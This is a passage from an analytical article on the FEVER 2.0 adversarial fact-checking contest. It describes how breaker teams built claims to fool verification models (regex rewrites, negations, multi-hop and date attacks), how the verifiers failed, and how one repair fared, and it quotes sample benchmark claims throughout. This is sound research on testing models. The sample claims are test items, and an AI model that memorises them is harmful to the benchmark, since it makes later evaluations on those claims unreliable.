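The dispute over NotClear may have kept NbAuzDrLqg out of second place. With the same raw potency, the team would have overtaken CUNLP if the annotators had accepted six more of its 102 hidden claims. If the published table covers the released half, the hidden half contained 14 NotClear claims. The annotators accepted at most five of these and so rejected at least nine, because the official breakdown lists every type with more than five accepted claims and omits NotClear. Among the released claims, about half of the rejected NotClear ones had no fault except the label.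 At that rate, accepting the team's interpretation would have added between five and seven accepted claims in the hidden half.

### Papelo's one-label set

The official report by Thorne and colleagues gives Papelo's disqualified set of NotEnoughInfo claims a correctness rate of 91.00%, the highest in the contest, and a potency of 64.79%. If the set had qualified, it would have come second, close behind TMLab, which scored 66.83%.

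Dividing Papelo's potency by its correctness rate gives a raw potency of about 71%, which is high for NotEnoughInfo claims. CUNLP's averaged 51%, and the verifiers failed on only about 24% of NbAuzDrLqg's balancing claims. Since NotEnoughInfo claims require no evidence, the verifiers can only have lost points on Papelo's by answering Supported or Refuted when, according to the team's labels, Wikipedia didn't justify either. The official report doesn't explain how Papelo produced such difficult claims.

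The balance rule did, however, keep the contest from rewarding a program that never checked anything. A program that answered NotEnoughInfo to every claim would have had a resilience of about 33% on the four sets that counted. Including Papelo's set would have raised this to about 48%, while the eight real verifiers would have averaged only 28.61%.

The rule also kept the breakers' workloads comparable. A team that submits only NotEnoughInfo claims doesn't have to find evidence sentences, and finding them can take longer than writing the claims. The organisers allowed small imbalances. NbAuzDrLqg, for example, submitted 63 Supported, 74 Refuted and 66 NotEnoughInfo claims.

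### Rewriting claims by rule

The organisers' attack changed the wording of existing FEVER claims and kept their evidence. Thorne and Vlachos started from frequent word pairs in the training claims. According to Thorne's thesis, "is a" occurred 14,254 times, "was born" 3,173 times and "starred in" 1,336 times. They turned such phrases into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text.

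For example, the pattern "(.+) is a (.+)" matches any claim with text before and after "is a". The program copies both pieces into a new sentence. Here are three ways to rewrite "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", a claim that is Refuted because Peter Yates directed the film.

| Type of rewrite | New claim | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving | There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt | Refuted |
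| Simple negation | Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni | Supported |
| Complex negation | There is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt | Supported |

Simple negation adds a word such as "not", sometimes with "definitely" or "certainly". Complex negation also changes the sentence's structure. The same sentence from the film's page settles all three claims, so the organisers didn't have to search for new evidence.

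The rule-based method produced many claims with little manual work. In the first version, 65 rules turned 2,708 development claims into 29,495 new ones, about 11 for each original. Thorne and Vlachos applied the negating rules only to Supported and Refuted claims, so just 15% of the new claims were NotEnoughInfo. To balance the set, they discarded surplus claims with the other two labels. A later version had 61 rules, of which 19 preserved the label, 19 made simple negations and 23 made complex ones.

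### When the rules went wrong

A regular expression matches characters without regard to their meaning, so one rule treated a description of a person as a name and produced "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". The same fault appears in the contest data. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "fever"*, which documents a copy of the data on a platform for sharing datasets and models, includes a sample claim that treats "Chinatown's writer" as a name.

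Thorne and Vlachos inspected 300 claims from the first version and found that 30 broke the guidelines. In 21 of these, a rule had used "it" for a person. The rules listed in Thorne's thesis fix this by using "they" for people.

Another rule in that list conflicts with the organisers' guidance. It replaces "an American" with "a Canadian" in Supported claims and changes the label to Refuted. But evidence that an actor is American doesn't rule out that the actor is also Canadian. By the reasoning the researchers applied to Shakira, the new claim should be NotEnoughInfo.

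### How much damage did the rules do?

In the organisers' trial of the potency metric, Thorne and colleagues compared the verifiers' results on rewritten claims with their results on the originals.

| Verifier | FEVER score, originals (%) | FEVER score, rewritten (%) | Fall in FEVER score (points) | Fall in evidence recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 73.87 | 56.36 | 17.51 | 21.47 |
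| UNC | 68.77 | 48.85 | 19.92 | 6.45 |
| UCLMR | 67.37 | 45.25 | 22.12 | 4.80 |
| Athene | 62.76 | 31.53 | 31.23 | 5.11 |

Athene lost half of its score. The paper's text puts the loss at 30.72 points, but its table gives that figure for label accuracy.

Most of the damage occurred at the inference step. The rewritten claims kept the names and other important words of the originals, so UNC, UCLMR and Athene could still find most of the evidence. Athene found complete evidence for 80.93% of the claims that needed it, but its FEVER score was only 31.53%. Papelo lost much more evidence because it used an inference network to select sentences, and the new wording affected that network too. Its score still fell the least, partly because it often answered NotEnoughInfo.

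In a separate test, Thorne and colleagues removed retrieval by giving the correct evidence directly to two inference networks used in their baseline verifiers. The rule-based attacks still reduced one network's accuracy from 82.38% to 62.56% and the other's from 83.58% to 60.66%.

Thorne and Vlachos had earlier tested the three types of rewrite separately on development claims. The figures are percentage-point drops in FEVER score.

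| Verifier | Label-preserving | Simple negation | Complex negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC | 20.48 | 21.59 | 29.89 |
| UCLMR | 22.07 | 25.47 | 31.98 |
| Athene | 29.45 | 15.04 | 19.25 |
| Papelo | 14.78 | 25.03 | 37.58 |

The paper prints Athene's first figure as 30.45, but Athene's scores before and after the rewrite differ by 29.45. Athene's unusual pattern probably comes from its tendency to answer Supported. The negated claims were all Supported or Refuted, so this answer was right more often on them than on the label-preserving claims, which could have any of the three labels.

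For the other three verifiers, negation did more damage than rewording alone. Thorne and Vlachos suggest that the verifiers relied too much on the words that a claim shares with its evidence. The evidence about *Bullitt* names D'Antoni as the film's producer, so it shares his name with both the original claim and its negation, although the two have opposite labels. The verifiers may also have learned from the training data that "not" usually means Refuted, which would mislead them when a rule negated a false claim to make a true one. The published results combine true and false negated claims, so they don't distinguish between these two explanations.

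## How badly did the verifiers fail, and where?

The eight verifiers averaged a FEVER score of 58.34% on ordinary test claims and a resilience of 28.55% against the attacks. Every verifier lost at least a third of its score. The table's results come from the official report by Thorne and colleagues.

| Verifier | Rank on ordinary claims | FEVER score on ordinary claims (%) | Resilience (%) | Difference (points) | Share of score lost (%) |
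|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 7 | 57.36 | 37.31 | 20.05 | 35 |
| UCLMR | 4 | 62.52 | 35.83 | 26.69 | 43 |
| DOMLIN | 1 | 68.46 | 35.82 | 32.64 | 48 |
| CUNLP | 2 | 67.08 | 32.92 | 34.16 | 51 |
| UNC | 3 | 64.21 | 30.47 | 33.74 | 53 |
| Athene | 5 | 61.58 | 25.35 | 36.23 | 59 |
| GPLSI | 6 | 58.07 | 19.63 | 38.44 | 66 |
| Baseline | 8 | 27.45 | 11.06 | 16.39 | 60 |

The baseline lost the fewest points only because it had few to lose.

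### Did the best verifiers stay the best?

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). If *d* is the difference between a verifier's two ranks and *n* is the number of verifiers,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 54}{8 \times 63} = 0.36$$

Papelo rose from seventh place to first, which accounts for 36 of the 54 in the sum of squared rank differences. Without Papelo, the correlation is 0.79. UCLMR rose from fourth to second. Without both systems, the remaining six verifiers finish in the same order on both measures.

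UCLMR may have had an advantage because its released model had been trained on the development claims that CUNLP altered to make many of its attacks. DOMLIN and CUNLP, the new verifiers that used BERT, scored highest on ordinary claims, but both finished behind two verifiers from 2018.

DOMLIN, Athene and GPLSI all used the same module to find pages, but DOMLIN's resilience was 10 points higher than Athene's and 16 points higher than GPLSI's. Much of what Athene and GPLSI lost must therefore have come from later steps.

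Small differences in resilience mean little. Treating the claims as a random sample gives each score a margin of error of about three points, mostly because of the two small sets. The top three verifiers were only 1.49 points apart.

### Why did Papelo come first?

Papelo's design made NotEnoughInfo its default answer. Malon (2019), in *Team Papelo*, describes a verifier that reads up to 50 sentences from each page it retrieves, an average of 128 per claim, and judges each sentence separately. It then applies three rules:

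- If any sentence supports the claim, answer Supported.
- If no sentence supports it but at least one refutes it, answer Refuted.
- Otherwise, answer NotEnoughInfo.

Papelo had no method for combining sentences. Malon left this out because only 623 of 9,999 development claims needed it, and he thought many of those needed less evidence than the annotators had recorded. The training data also biased it towards caution, since 93% of the sentences neither supported nor refuted the claim.

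One of CUNLP's claims is that Rob Letterman, who co-wrote *Shark Tale*, directed *Goosebumps*. Verifying it takes evidence from two pages, and no single sentence supports the whole claim. If Papelo judges each sentence correctly, it therefore answers NotEnoughInfo, which is wrong. But if Wikipedia has no evidence for the second half of such a claim, the same answer is correct.

The organisers had already seen this behaviour in their own tests, where Papelo answered NotEnoughInfo to most of the claims they had altered. Thorne and Vlachos's FEVER scores for two kinds of altered claim show how much this helped Papelo.

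| Verifier | Reworded claims, with all three labels (%) | Complex negations, with no NotEnoughInfo claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.21 | 28.81 |
| UCLMR | 50.25 | 41.86 |
| UNC | 48.21 | 40.67 |
| Athene | 35.40 | 46.45 |

Papelo went from first to last when NotEnoughInfo was never the right answer. It again had the highest resilience (58.66%) on the balanced sets in the organisers' later trial, followed by UNC (51.09%).

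Papelo's use of a transformer may also have helped. Thorne repeated the tests for his thesis with a newer verifier, and the two transformer-based verifiers came first and second. He attributes this to their greater accuracy on the attacks, although he notes that Papelo kept a high score by defaulting to NotEnoughInfo. In the contest, DOMLIN and CUNLP also used a transformer, BERT, but finished behind Papelo. Hidey and colleagues say Papelo's transformer had no pre-training, but Malon started from a model that OpenAI had pre-trained on a large collection of books.

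No published account lists the labels that Papelo gave in the contest, so this explanation rests on the earlier tests and on Papelo's design. But Papelo could have reached its score of 37.31% without much skill at finding evidence. If it got 90% of the NotEnoughInfo claims right, it needed to succeed on only 11% of the others.

A more recent experiment shows how strongly results on NotEnoughInfo claims depend on what a verifier finds. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier built on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on 93 claims from FEVER 2.0. When the verifier could search only 52 passages, all of them evidence for the sample's Supported and Refuted claims, it labelled 25 of the 31 NotEnoughInfo claims correctly. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it got only eight right, because it found related pages and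 mostly answered Supported or Refuted. Its results on the other 62 claims barely changed, from 44 right to 45.

Answering NotEnoughInfo after an unsuccessful search is reasonable, and for many users it would be better than a confident mistake. But under the FEVER score, a verifier that searched well and found nothing gets the same credit as one that missed the relevant page.

### Could a program that checked nothing have done as well?

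A program that always answered NotEnoughInfo would have a resilience of 33.33% on sets with equal numbers of the three labels. Only Papelo, UCLMR and DOMLIN scored higher. The hidden sets may not have been perfectly balanced, though, and the organisers did not publish label counts for them. Hugging Face's data card for the released half repeats the rule that labels be balanced but gives no counts either.

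For two breakers, other published figures allow an estimate of the share of hidden claims labelled NotEnoughInfo. CUNLP's full submission had 333 claims with each label. Hidey and colleagues' percentages for the released half imply about 167 NotEnoughInfo claims there, leaving about 166 among the 501 hidden claims, or 33%. For NbAuzDrLqg, Kim and Allan's counts leave between 32 and 34 among the 102 hidden claims, also about a third. The organisers balanced their rule-based samples in earlier tests and presumably did so again.

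TMLab's set is harder to check. Humans wrote a third of its claims, and apparently nearly all of those were Supported. Only 13.7% of the claims that Niewiński and colleagues generated were NotEnoughInfo, so to find the 52 needed for a balanced set, the team would have had to generate about 380 claims and discard most of the Refuted ones.

If TMLab did this, the program that always answered NotEnoughInfo would have scored about 33.1%, almost level with CUNLP's verifier at 32.92%. If it didn't, only about a tenth of TMLab's set was NotEnoughInfo claims, so the program would have scored about 27%, and UNC and CUNLP would also have beaten it. Either way, Athene, GPLSI and the baseline scored lower than the program, which uses nothing from Wikipedia.

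That program would be useless, because it could never confirm or refute anything. A resilience of around 30% is a weak sign that a verifier can check claims, since it could get most of that score without finding evidence.

### Missing evidence or wrong judgement?

A verifier can fail because it doesn't find the evidence or because it misjudges the evidence it finds. The official breakdown by type of attack gives some indication of which happened. The last column of the table is the share of answers that had the right label but lacked a complete set of evidence.

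| Attack | Accepted claims | Right label (%) | FEVER score (%) | Right label without evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubsetNum (NbAuzDrLqg) | 38 | 16.12 | 0.00 | 16.12 |
| Paraphrases (TMLab) | 9 | 43.06 | 0.00 | 43.06 |
| Multi-hop temporal (CUNLP) | 24 | 24.48 | 8.33 | 16.15 |
| Date manipulation (CUNLP) | 94 | 34.18 | 27.53 | 6.65 |
| Lexical substitution (CUNLP) | 71 | 29.08 | 28.87 | 0.21 |
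| Multi-hop (CUNLP) | 130 | 51.64 | 31.54 | 20.10 |
| Generated (TMLab) | 44 | 40.63 | 38.07 | 2.56 |
| Conjunction (CUNLP) | 50 | 42.50 | 38.25 | 4.25 |
| Additional unverifiable proposition (CUNLP) | 20 | 55.63 | 55.63 | 0.00 |
| Balancing claims (NbAuzDrLqg) | 18 | 76.39 | 76.39 | 0.00 |

The table leaves out the rule-based claims and 19 accepted claims from CUNLP, probably the ones with ambiguous names. The 29.08% label accuracy for lexical substitution may be a misprint, because no whole number of correct answers gives that percentage.

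The verifiers often chose the right label for TMLab's nine paraphrases but never returned a complete evidence set, which makes these claims the clearest case of missing evidence.

On the 38 SubsetNum claims, which compare the areas of two places, the verifiers gave the right label in only 49 of 304 answers. These claims were all Supported or Refuted, in roughly equal numbers, so guessing between those two labels would have been right about half the time. The verifiers must often have answered NotEnoughInfo instead, which suggests they hadn't found the evidence for the comparison. However, the claims all came from a single template, so they amount to one test repeated many times.

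The multi-hop temporal claims, which require comparing dates from different pages, were nearly as hard. The published average and spread imply that six verifiers succeeded on two of the 24 claims, one on a single claim and one on three. The hidden set contained about three NotEnoughInfo claims of this type, which probably account for most of the successes. The verifiers may therefore have had almost no success at comparing dates.

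### One verifier's failures in detail

The last column of the breakdown understates how often evidence was missing, because a verifier that lacks evidence may also choose the wrong label. Separating the two kinds of failure requires knowing how often a verifier found the evidence, whatever label it gave. Hidey and colleagues published this figure for their original CUNLP verifier on their own attacks in the released half. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

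| Attack | Claims | Succeeded | Failed with evidence missing | Failed with evidence found or not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 86 | 17 | 61 | 8 |
| Multi-hop temporal | 30 | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| Ambiguous entity | 24 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| Lexical substitution | 84 | 21 | 24 | 39 |
| Date manipulation | 142 | 39 | 20 | 83 |
| Conjunction | 59 | 10 | 2 | 47 |
| Additional unverifiable proposition | 25 | 12 | 0 | 13 |
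| Total | 450 | 113 | 142 | 195 |

The multi-hop row appears to leave out NotEnoughInfo claims. In the other rows, the last column includes NotEnoughInfo claims that the verifier labelled Supported or Refuted.

The verifiers failed on multi-hop claims mainly because they didn't retrieve all the evidence. CUNLP's verifier had incomplete evidence in 61 of its 69 failures, although it still gave the right label in 31 of those 61 cases. These claims had two possible labels, so guessing would do about as well.

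The verifier found complete evidence for 23 of the 25 conjunctions that needed it, but succeeded on only 10 of the 59 conjunctions overall. Its BERT network apparently had trouble with claims whose two halves needed different answers. The verifier also misjudged most claims with altered dates. It found the evidence for about 80% of those that needed it, but could not reliably work out, for example, that "4 years before 2005" means 2001.

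Overall, 58% of the failures occurred when the verifier had the evidence or didn't need any. This share depends on the mix of attacks, and more multi-hop claims would have lowered it. Some of these failures may be the breakers' mistakes, because the figures seem to include claims that the annotators rejected.

### Giving the verifiers the evidence

The two inference networks that Thorne and colleagues tested lost 20 to 23 points of accuracy on claims altered by rules, even when given the correct evidence sentences. Results from an earlier version of the test show which changes reduced accuracy the most.

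| Change to the claim | Decomposable attention, before and after (%) | ESIM, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording with the same label | 88.69 → 76.80 | 88.27 → 72.11 |
| Simple negation | 89.03 → 56.97 | 88.65 → 57.93 |
| Complex negation | 88.50 → 48.85 | 86.49 → 53.91 |

Both networks compare the words of the claim with those of the evidence. Rewording alone lowered their scores by 12 to 16 points, but negation lowered them by more than 30. The networks had the right evidence throughout, so retrieval can't have caused these drops.

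Better language models reduced the problem only slightly. In Thorne's later tests, BERT fell from 85.37% to 61.96%, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained more extensively, fell from 86.92% to 67.37%. Retrieval declined much less. Thorne's best combination of page search and sentence selection found 88.22% of the evidence for the original claims and 85.08% for the altered ones.

The same attack lowered the complete baseline verifier's FEVER score by only 9.41 points, less than half the loss with perfect evidence. The verifier already failed on most of the original claims, often because it hadn't found the evidence, so it had fewer points to lose. Looking only at points lost can therefore make a weak verifier seem more robust than it is.

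These tests cover only attacks that left the evidence unchanged, so they don't show how well the networks would have classified multi-hop or SubsetNum claims if given all the right sentences. The experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues offers some evidence on a wider mix of contest claims. When evidence was easy to find, their verifier made 18 errors on the 62 Supported and Refuted claims. In 15 of these errors, it had complete evidence but gave the wrong answer, and in the other three it failed to produce a valid reply.

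### Broken verifiers or harder claims?

The fall from 58% to 29% seems to reflect both small changes to claims the verifiers would otherwise have handled and claims that were harder to verify. The rule-based attack and some of CUNLP's edits made small changes to ordinary claims, often keeping the same evidence. Other attacks produced harder claims, such as multi-hop claims, which were made from simple ones but require evidence from an extra page, and SubsetNum claims, which were not adapted from easier ones.

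Verifiers already did poorly on multi-hop claims before anyone attacked them, as Hidey and Diab's results from the first contest showed. CUNLP submitted many more such claims, which gave this known weakness more weight. That was useful, but it wasn't a new way to mislead a verifier.

Nobody measured how people would have scored on the same claims. The closest figure is the annotator agreement Thorne and colleagues report for ordinary FEVER claims, but it covers only labels, whereas the verifiers also had to return the right sentences. TMLab's two linguists often disagreed about the labels of generated claims, so people would probably have lost points on some attacks too. Without a human score, we can't tell how much of the 30-point fall reflects a weakness specific to the verifiers.

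The breakers could also use the sandbox to select attacks that worked well against these verifiers. Such attacks will usually look stronger against those verifiers than against a new one. If DOMLIN joined the sandbox late, as Kim and Allan's list suggests, the breakers had less chance to tune their claims against it than against the other seven.

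## What did the only repaired system gain?

CUNLP, the only team to enter the fixing phase, raised its verifier's resilience from 32.92% to 36.61%. In the official results by Thorne and colleagues, its FEVER score on ordinary claims also rose, from 67.08% to 68.80%. The repaired verifier would have come first on ordinary claims and second for resilience, behind Papelo at 37.31%. It still lost 47% of its ordinary score under attack, compared with 51% before the repair.

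The team added a network to rank pages, redesigned how the verifier chose sentences and labels, and wrote rules for dates.

### Ranking pages in sequence

The repaired verifier first collects the 30 pages that best match the claim's rare words, then adds pages from Google and from searches for the claim's names and noun phrases. A pointer network then selects five of these pages one at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones.

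This should help when a claim doesn't name every page needed to verify it. Hidey and colleagues give the example "Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya", which names her but also requires the page on Barack Obama.

Whole pages were too long for BERT, so the team trained it to predict from the title alone whether a page was likely to contain the evidence. The training data paired claims with 140,085 titles of correct pages and 630,265 titles of other candidates. BERT classified 90.0% of a separate set of pairs correctly, but rejecting every title would have scored 84%, because 84% of those pairs had the wrong page. The pointer network used BERT's representations of the titles rather than these yes-or-no predictions.

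### A label after every sentence

The original verifier already used a pointer network to pick sentences one by one, but it chose a label only after picking them all. The new network also predicts a label after each sentence. For the claim about Michelle Obama's husband, the correct sequence could be:

1. The network picks a sentence stating that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. The label is NotEnoughInfo, because nothing yet connects him to the claim.
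2. It picks a sentence stating that Michelle Obama is married to him. The label changes to Refuted.
3. It picks three more sentences, and the label stays Refuted.

The verifier reaches its final answer by averaging each label's probability over the steps. The team hoped this would make it less sensitive to a single irrelevant sentence.

The team trained the new network directly on the correct sentences and labels instead of using reinforcement learning. If $s_t$ is the correct sentence at step $t$, $l_t$ is the correct label at that step and $k$ is the number of steps, training minimises

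$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log P(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}) \; - \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log P(l_t)$$

The first part is large when the network gives the correct sentences a low probability, and the second is large when it gives the correct labels a low probability. With five steps, each training claim supplies five labels instead of one.

### Rules for dates

The team considered neural networks unreliable with numbers, so it wrote the date rules by hand. A program splits the claim and the selected sentences into short statements, each with a verb and the words before and after it, and keeps the parts that contain dates. It then applies one of three rules:

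- If the claim gives a period, such as "between" two years, check whether the date in the evidence falls within it.
- If the claim counts from a date, as in "3 years after 2009", do the sum and compare the result with the date in the evidence.
- If the claim simply puts something before, after or in a certain year, compare that year with the date in the evidence.

One claim is that the Latvian Soviet Socialist Republic belonged to the Soviet Union "3 years after 2009". The program adds 3 to 2009 and gets 2012. The date in the evidence is 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved, so the program labels the claim Refuted.

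Hidey (2020) points out in *Content Selection for Effective Counter-Argument Generation* that the rules can go wrong because the program compares the two dates without determining whether they refer to the same thing. Latvia was a Soviet republic for decades, so the same claim with "3 years after 1980" would be true. But if the rule requires the dates to match, the program would compare 1983 with 1991 and wrongly refute the claim.

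### Which change helped most?

Hidey and colleagues tested versions of the verifier on the 1,174 released adversarial claims. In the table, each row adds one change to the row above. These scores count every claim equally, so they aren't directly comparable with resilience.

| Version | Right label (%) | Complete evidence found (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 44.04 | 57.56 | 36.20 |
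| With new sentence selection and labelling | 44.29 | 58.32 | 39.86 |
| With page ranking as well | 45.14 | 63.28 | 41.91 |
| With date rules as well | 48.13 | 63.28 | 43.36 |

The new sentence selection and labelling accounted for about half of the 7.16-point gain but hardly changed how often the verifier found the evidence or chose the right label. Successes rose by 43 claims, although right labels rose by only three, because the number of right labels that earned nothing for lack of evidence fell from 92 to 52.

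There are two likely reasons. The new network may have been better at choosing the right label when it had the evidence, as the team intended. It may also have answered NotEnoughInfo more often, which would lose some lucky guesses of Supported or Refuted but gain correct NotEnoughInfo answers, which need no evidence. The team didn't publish how often each version gave each label, but the results by type of attack suggest that the second reason mattered.

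Page ranking mainly improved retrieval. On adversarial claims, it raised the share with complete evidence by about five points, but the FEVER score by only two. Retrieval barely improved on ordinary development claims, where the new ranking kept the necessary pages 94.7% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the team's earlier method.

The date rules produced 35 more correct labels but only 17 more successes. In the other cases, the verifier hadn't returned the complete recorded evidence, so a rule may have reached the correct label by using a date from another sentence.

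### Where the repair worked and where it failed

The next table compares the original and repaired verifiers on CUNLP's own attacks in the released half.

| Attack | Claims | Complete evidence found (%) | Right label (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 59 | 92.00 → 92.00 | 16.95 → 40.68 | 16.95 → 40.68 |
| Additional unverifiable proposition | 25 | Not needed | 48.00 → 80.00 | 48.00 → 80.00 |
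| Date manipulation | 142 | 79.59 → 79.59 | 30.99 → 53.52 | 27.46 → 42.25 |
| Ambiguous entity | 24 | 62.50 → 79.17 | 70.83 → 79.17 | 58.33 → 70.83 |
| Lexical substitution | 84 | 65.71 → 75.71 | 33.33 → 29.76 | 25.00 → 26.19 |
| Multi-hop | 86 | 29.07 → 45.35 | 55.81 → 33.72 | 19.77 → 17.44 |
| Multi-hop temporal | 30 | 10.34 → 13.79 | 3.33 → 3.33 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

The clearest gains were on conjunctions, unverifiable additions and altered dates. The verifier found no more evidence for these claims than before, so the improvement came from better labels. It succeeded on 60 of the 142 date claims, up from 39. But it still mislabeled 66 of them, even though the team had written both the attack and the rules meant to counter it.

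For multi-hop claims, the repair improved retrieval but not the final result. For example, the claim "Honeymoon is a major-label record by Elizabeth Woolridge Grant" uses the legal name of the singer Lana Del Rey. The original verifier retrieved the page on honeymoons, while the repaired one retrieved the pages for both the singer and her album. Over all 86 claims, the repaired verifier retrieved complete evidence for 39, up from 25, but it labeled 29 correctly, down from 48, and its successes fell from 17 to 15.

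The drop of two successes could easily be chance, but Hidey and colleagues found the fall in label accuracy statistically significant. They suspect the verifier relied partly on the wording of claims or on how common each label was, rather than comparing claims with evidence. The original verifier often lacked the evidence, so many of its right answers must have been guesses.

Guessing less often doesn't explain the whole fall. With complete evidence, the original verifier labelled 17 of 25 multi-hop claims correctly, and the repaired one only 15 of 39. Averaging the labels may be one cause. When a claim needs two sentences, the correct label after the first is NotEnoughInfo, and this counts towards the average even if the second sentence supports or refutes the claim. Another weakness, which Hidey names in his thesis, is that the network compares the claim with each selected sentence separately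 and never processes the sentences together as one text.

Predicting NotEnoughInfo more often would fit most of this pattern. All the unverifiable additions and more than half of the released conjunctions had that label, and the verifier improved on both. The multi-hop row apparently contains only Supported and Refuted claims, where the same shift would make results worse. About 49 multi-hop claims labelled NotEnoughInfo seem to be missing from the table, and including them might turn the small loss into a gain.

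The repairs did not improve the verifier's performance on multi-hop temporal claims. One such claim is that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the competition first took place. The repaired verifier found the right pages, including the one on Bobby Orr, who was that player, but it could not determine that his birth in 1948 came before 1976. The date rules compare a date in the claim with one in the evidence, but this claim requires comparing two dates from the evidence.

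### A gain reported as almost ten times larger

Kim and Allan, who competed as NbAuzDrLqg, report a much larger gain from the repair. They write that CUNLP's FEVER score rose almost 36 points, from 32.92% to 68.80%. But the first number is the original verifier's resilience to attacks, and the second is the repaired verifier's score on ordinary claims.

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
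|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER score on ordinary claims | 67.08 | 68.80 | 1.72 |
| Resilience | 32.92 | 36.61 | 3.69 |

This mistake led Kim and Allan to suggest, wrongly, that the breakers' claims lacked variety and that the fixers could therefore deal with them by hand or by training a model on them. The repaired verifier still failed on most of the attacks. CUNLP also reports training only on the original FEVER data, so its results don't show how much a verifier would gain from training on the released attacks.

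### Did the repair make the verifier robust?

CUNLP had designed the repair with its own attacks in mind. The date rules, for example, reverse the kind of change made by the team's date manipulation attack. CUNLP had also written 501 of the 1,180 hidden claims, and these carried about 26% of the weight in the resilience score.

The published results for the released half give an estimate of how much the repair helped with other attacks. On the 450 CUNLP claims in the table by attack type, the verifier's successes rose from 113 to 158, a gain of 10.0 percentage points. On the other 724 released claims, they rose from 312 to 351, a gain of 5.4 points. Those 724 apparently include CUNLP's missing multi-hop claims, so the gain on other breakers' attacks may have been smaller than 5.4 points.

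No one has published the repaired verifier's results for each breaker in the hidden set. But if it gained 10.0 points on CUNLP's hidden claims too, its average gain on the other three sets would be

$$\frac{3.69 - 0.26 \times 10.0}{0.74} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

That is close to the 1.72 points it gained on ordinary claims. On this estimate, the repair improved the verifier somewhat in general and much more against its makers' own attacks, but gave it little extra protection against attacks by others.

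A second breaking round would have been a fairer test, but the contest ended with the fixing phase. Breakers who knew about the date rules could have looked for ways around them, for instance by replacing "3 years after 2009" with "3 years after Barack Obama became president", which means the same but contains no date for the program to use. With only one fixer, it is also impossible to tell whether a different approach, such as training on the released claims, would have worked better.

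Hidey later tested the repaired verifier, without retraining it, on 50 energy-saving tips from Twitter and Reddit, half of them true. It answered NotEnoughInfo every time, whether it searched Wikipedia or used Google's results. Wikipedia often had nothing relevant, so that answer was reasonable there, but human annotators had judged the tips using the same web pages that Google returned. Hidey attributes the failure to the tips' longer and more complicated sentences. The test was small and far from what the team had designed the verifier for, but it shows that the improvements didn't carry over to these everyday claims.

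Hidey and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier built as a series of separate steps may need a new repair for each new type of attack. They suggest training all the steps together, or adding a program that rewrites unfamiliar claims to resemble those in FEVER. Rewriting might help with odd phrasing, but it would have to preserve each claim's meaning, which the automatic rewriting methods in the organisers' trial often failed to do.

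## Do these claims still defeat newer verifiers?

When researchers supply the evidence, the best later models give the right label to about four in five of the contest's Supported and Refuted claims. It is much less clear whether newer verifiers can find that evidence themselves. Nobody appears to have published a large language model's score on the full released set. The closest is a 2026 test on 93 of the contest's claims.

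### What the organisers released

The public data consists of 1,174 claims, the half that fixers received. Thorne and colleagues kept the other half as a blind test set. The copy on Hugging Face gives each claim's text and label, some identification numbers, and the Wikipedia page and line number of each evidence sentence. It has 2,384 rows because each evidence sentence has its own row, so averaging over rows counts some claims more than once.

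The data doesn't include which team wrote a claim, what kind of attack it was or whether the annotators accepted it. Researchers can't calculate resilience without the teams' names, because it weights each team's set separately. They also need the attack types to tell whether a better score comes from multi-hop claims or from altered dates.

The missing verdicts also matter because the release must include nearly all the rejected claims from its half of the submissions. The released and hidden sets together are only four claims short of the submitted total. Hugging Face's description mentions that people checked the submissions for correctness, which could wrongly suggest that every released claim passed. If the annotators were about as strict with both halves, roughly 230 of the released claims are faulty. Some of these only have bad grammar, but others have the wrong label, and a perfect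 verifier would lose points on them.

### What a score means today

The claims and their labels have been online since 2019, so a language model may have been trained on them, and a verifier that searches the web could find the dataset.

The evidence comes from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, which causes problems especially for NotEnoughInfo claims. CUNLP gave that label to "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author" because Leigh's page didn't mention New York. She was born in California, so a verifier with web access could reasonably answer Refuted, but that answer would count as an error.

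Many later papers also make the task easier by giving the model the correct evidence sentences and reporting only label accuracy. This removes the retrieval failures that caused most of CUNLP's multi-hop errors. Some leave out NotEnoughInfo claims too, and a version of the data on Hugging Face (2023), modified by Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI, drops them automatically. Guessing between the two remaining labels would be right about half the time.

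### Better training data

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay tested one way to make models rely more on evidence in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021). Their dataset, VitaminC, pairs claims with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, mostly from before and after an edit. One edit changed the figure for the Toyota Prius family's total sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. A claim that sales exceeded 5 million is false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one, so a model can't learn the label from the claim alone.

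The researchers trained ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, on different datasets. They then tested it on the 766 released contest claims labeled Supported or Refuted, with the correct evidence supplied. That apparently leaves 408 NotEnoughInfo claims, or 35% of those released, close to the third that the rules required.

After training on FEVER, the larger ALBERT model labelled 96.47% of ordinary claims correctly but only 72.58% of the contest's claims. Retrieval can't explain this difference, because the model was given the evidence in both tests. Training on VitaminC instead raised its accuracy on the contest's claims to 82.51% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims to 75.99%. When trained on both datasets, the model kept most of the gain on the contest's claims, at 80.94%, and nearly matched its original accuracy on ordinary claims, at 96.05%.

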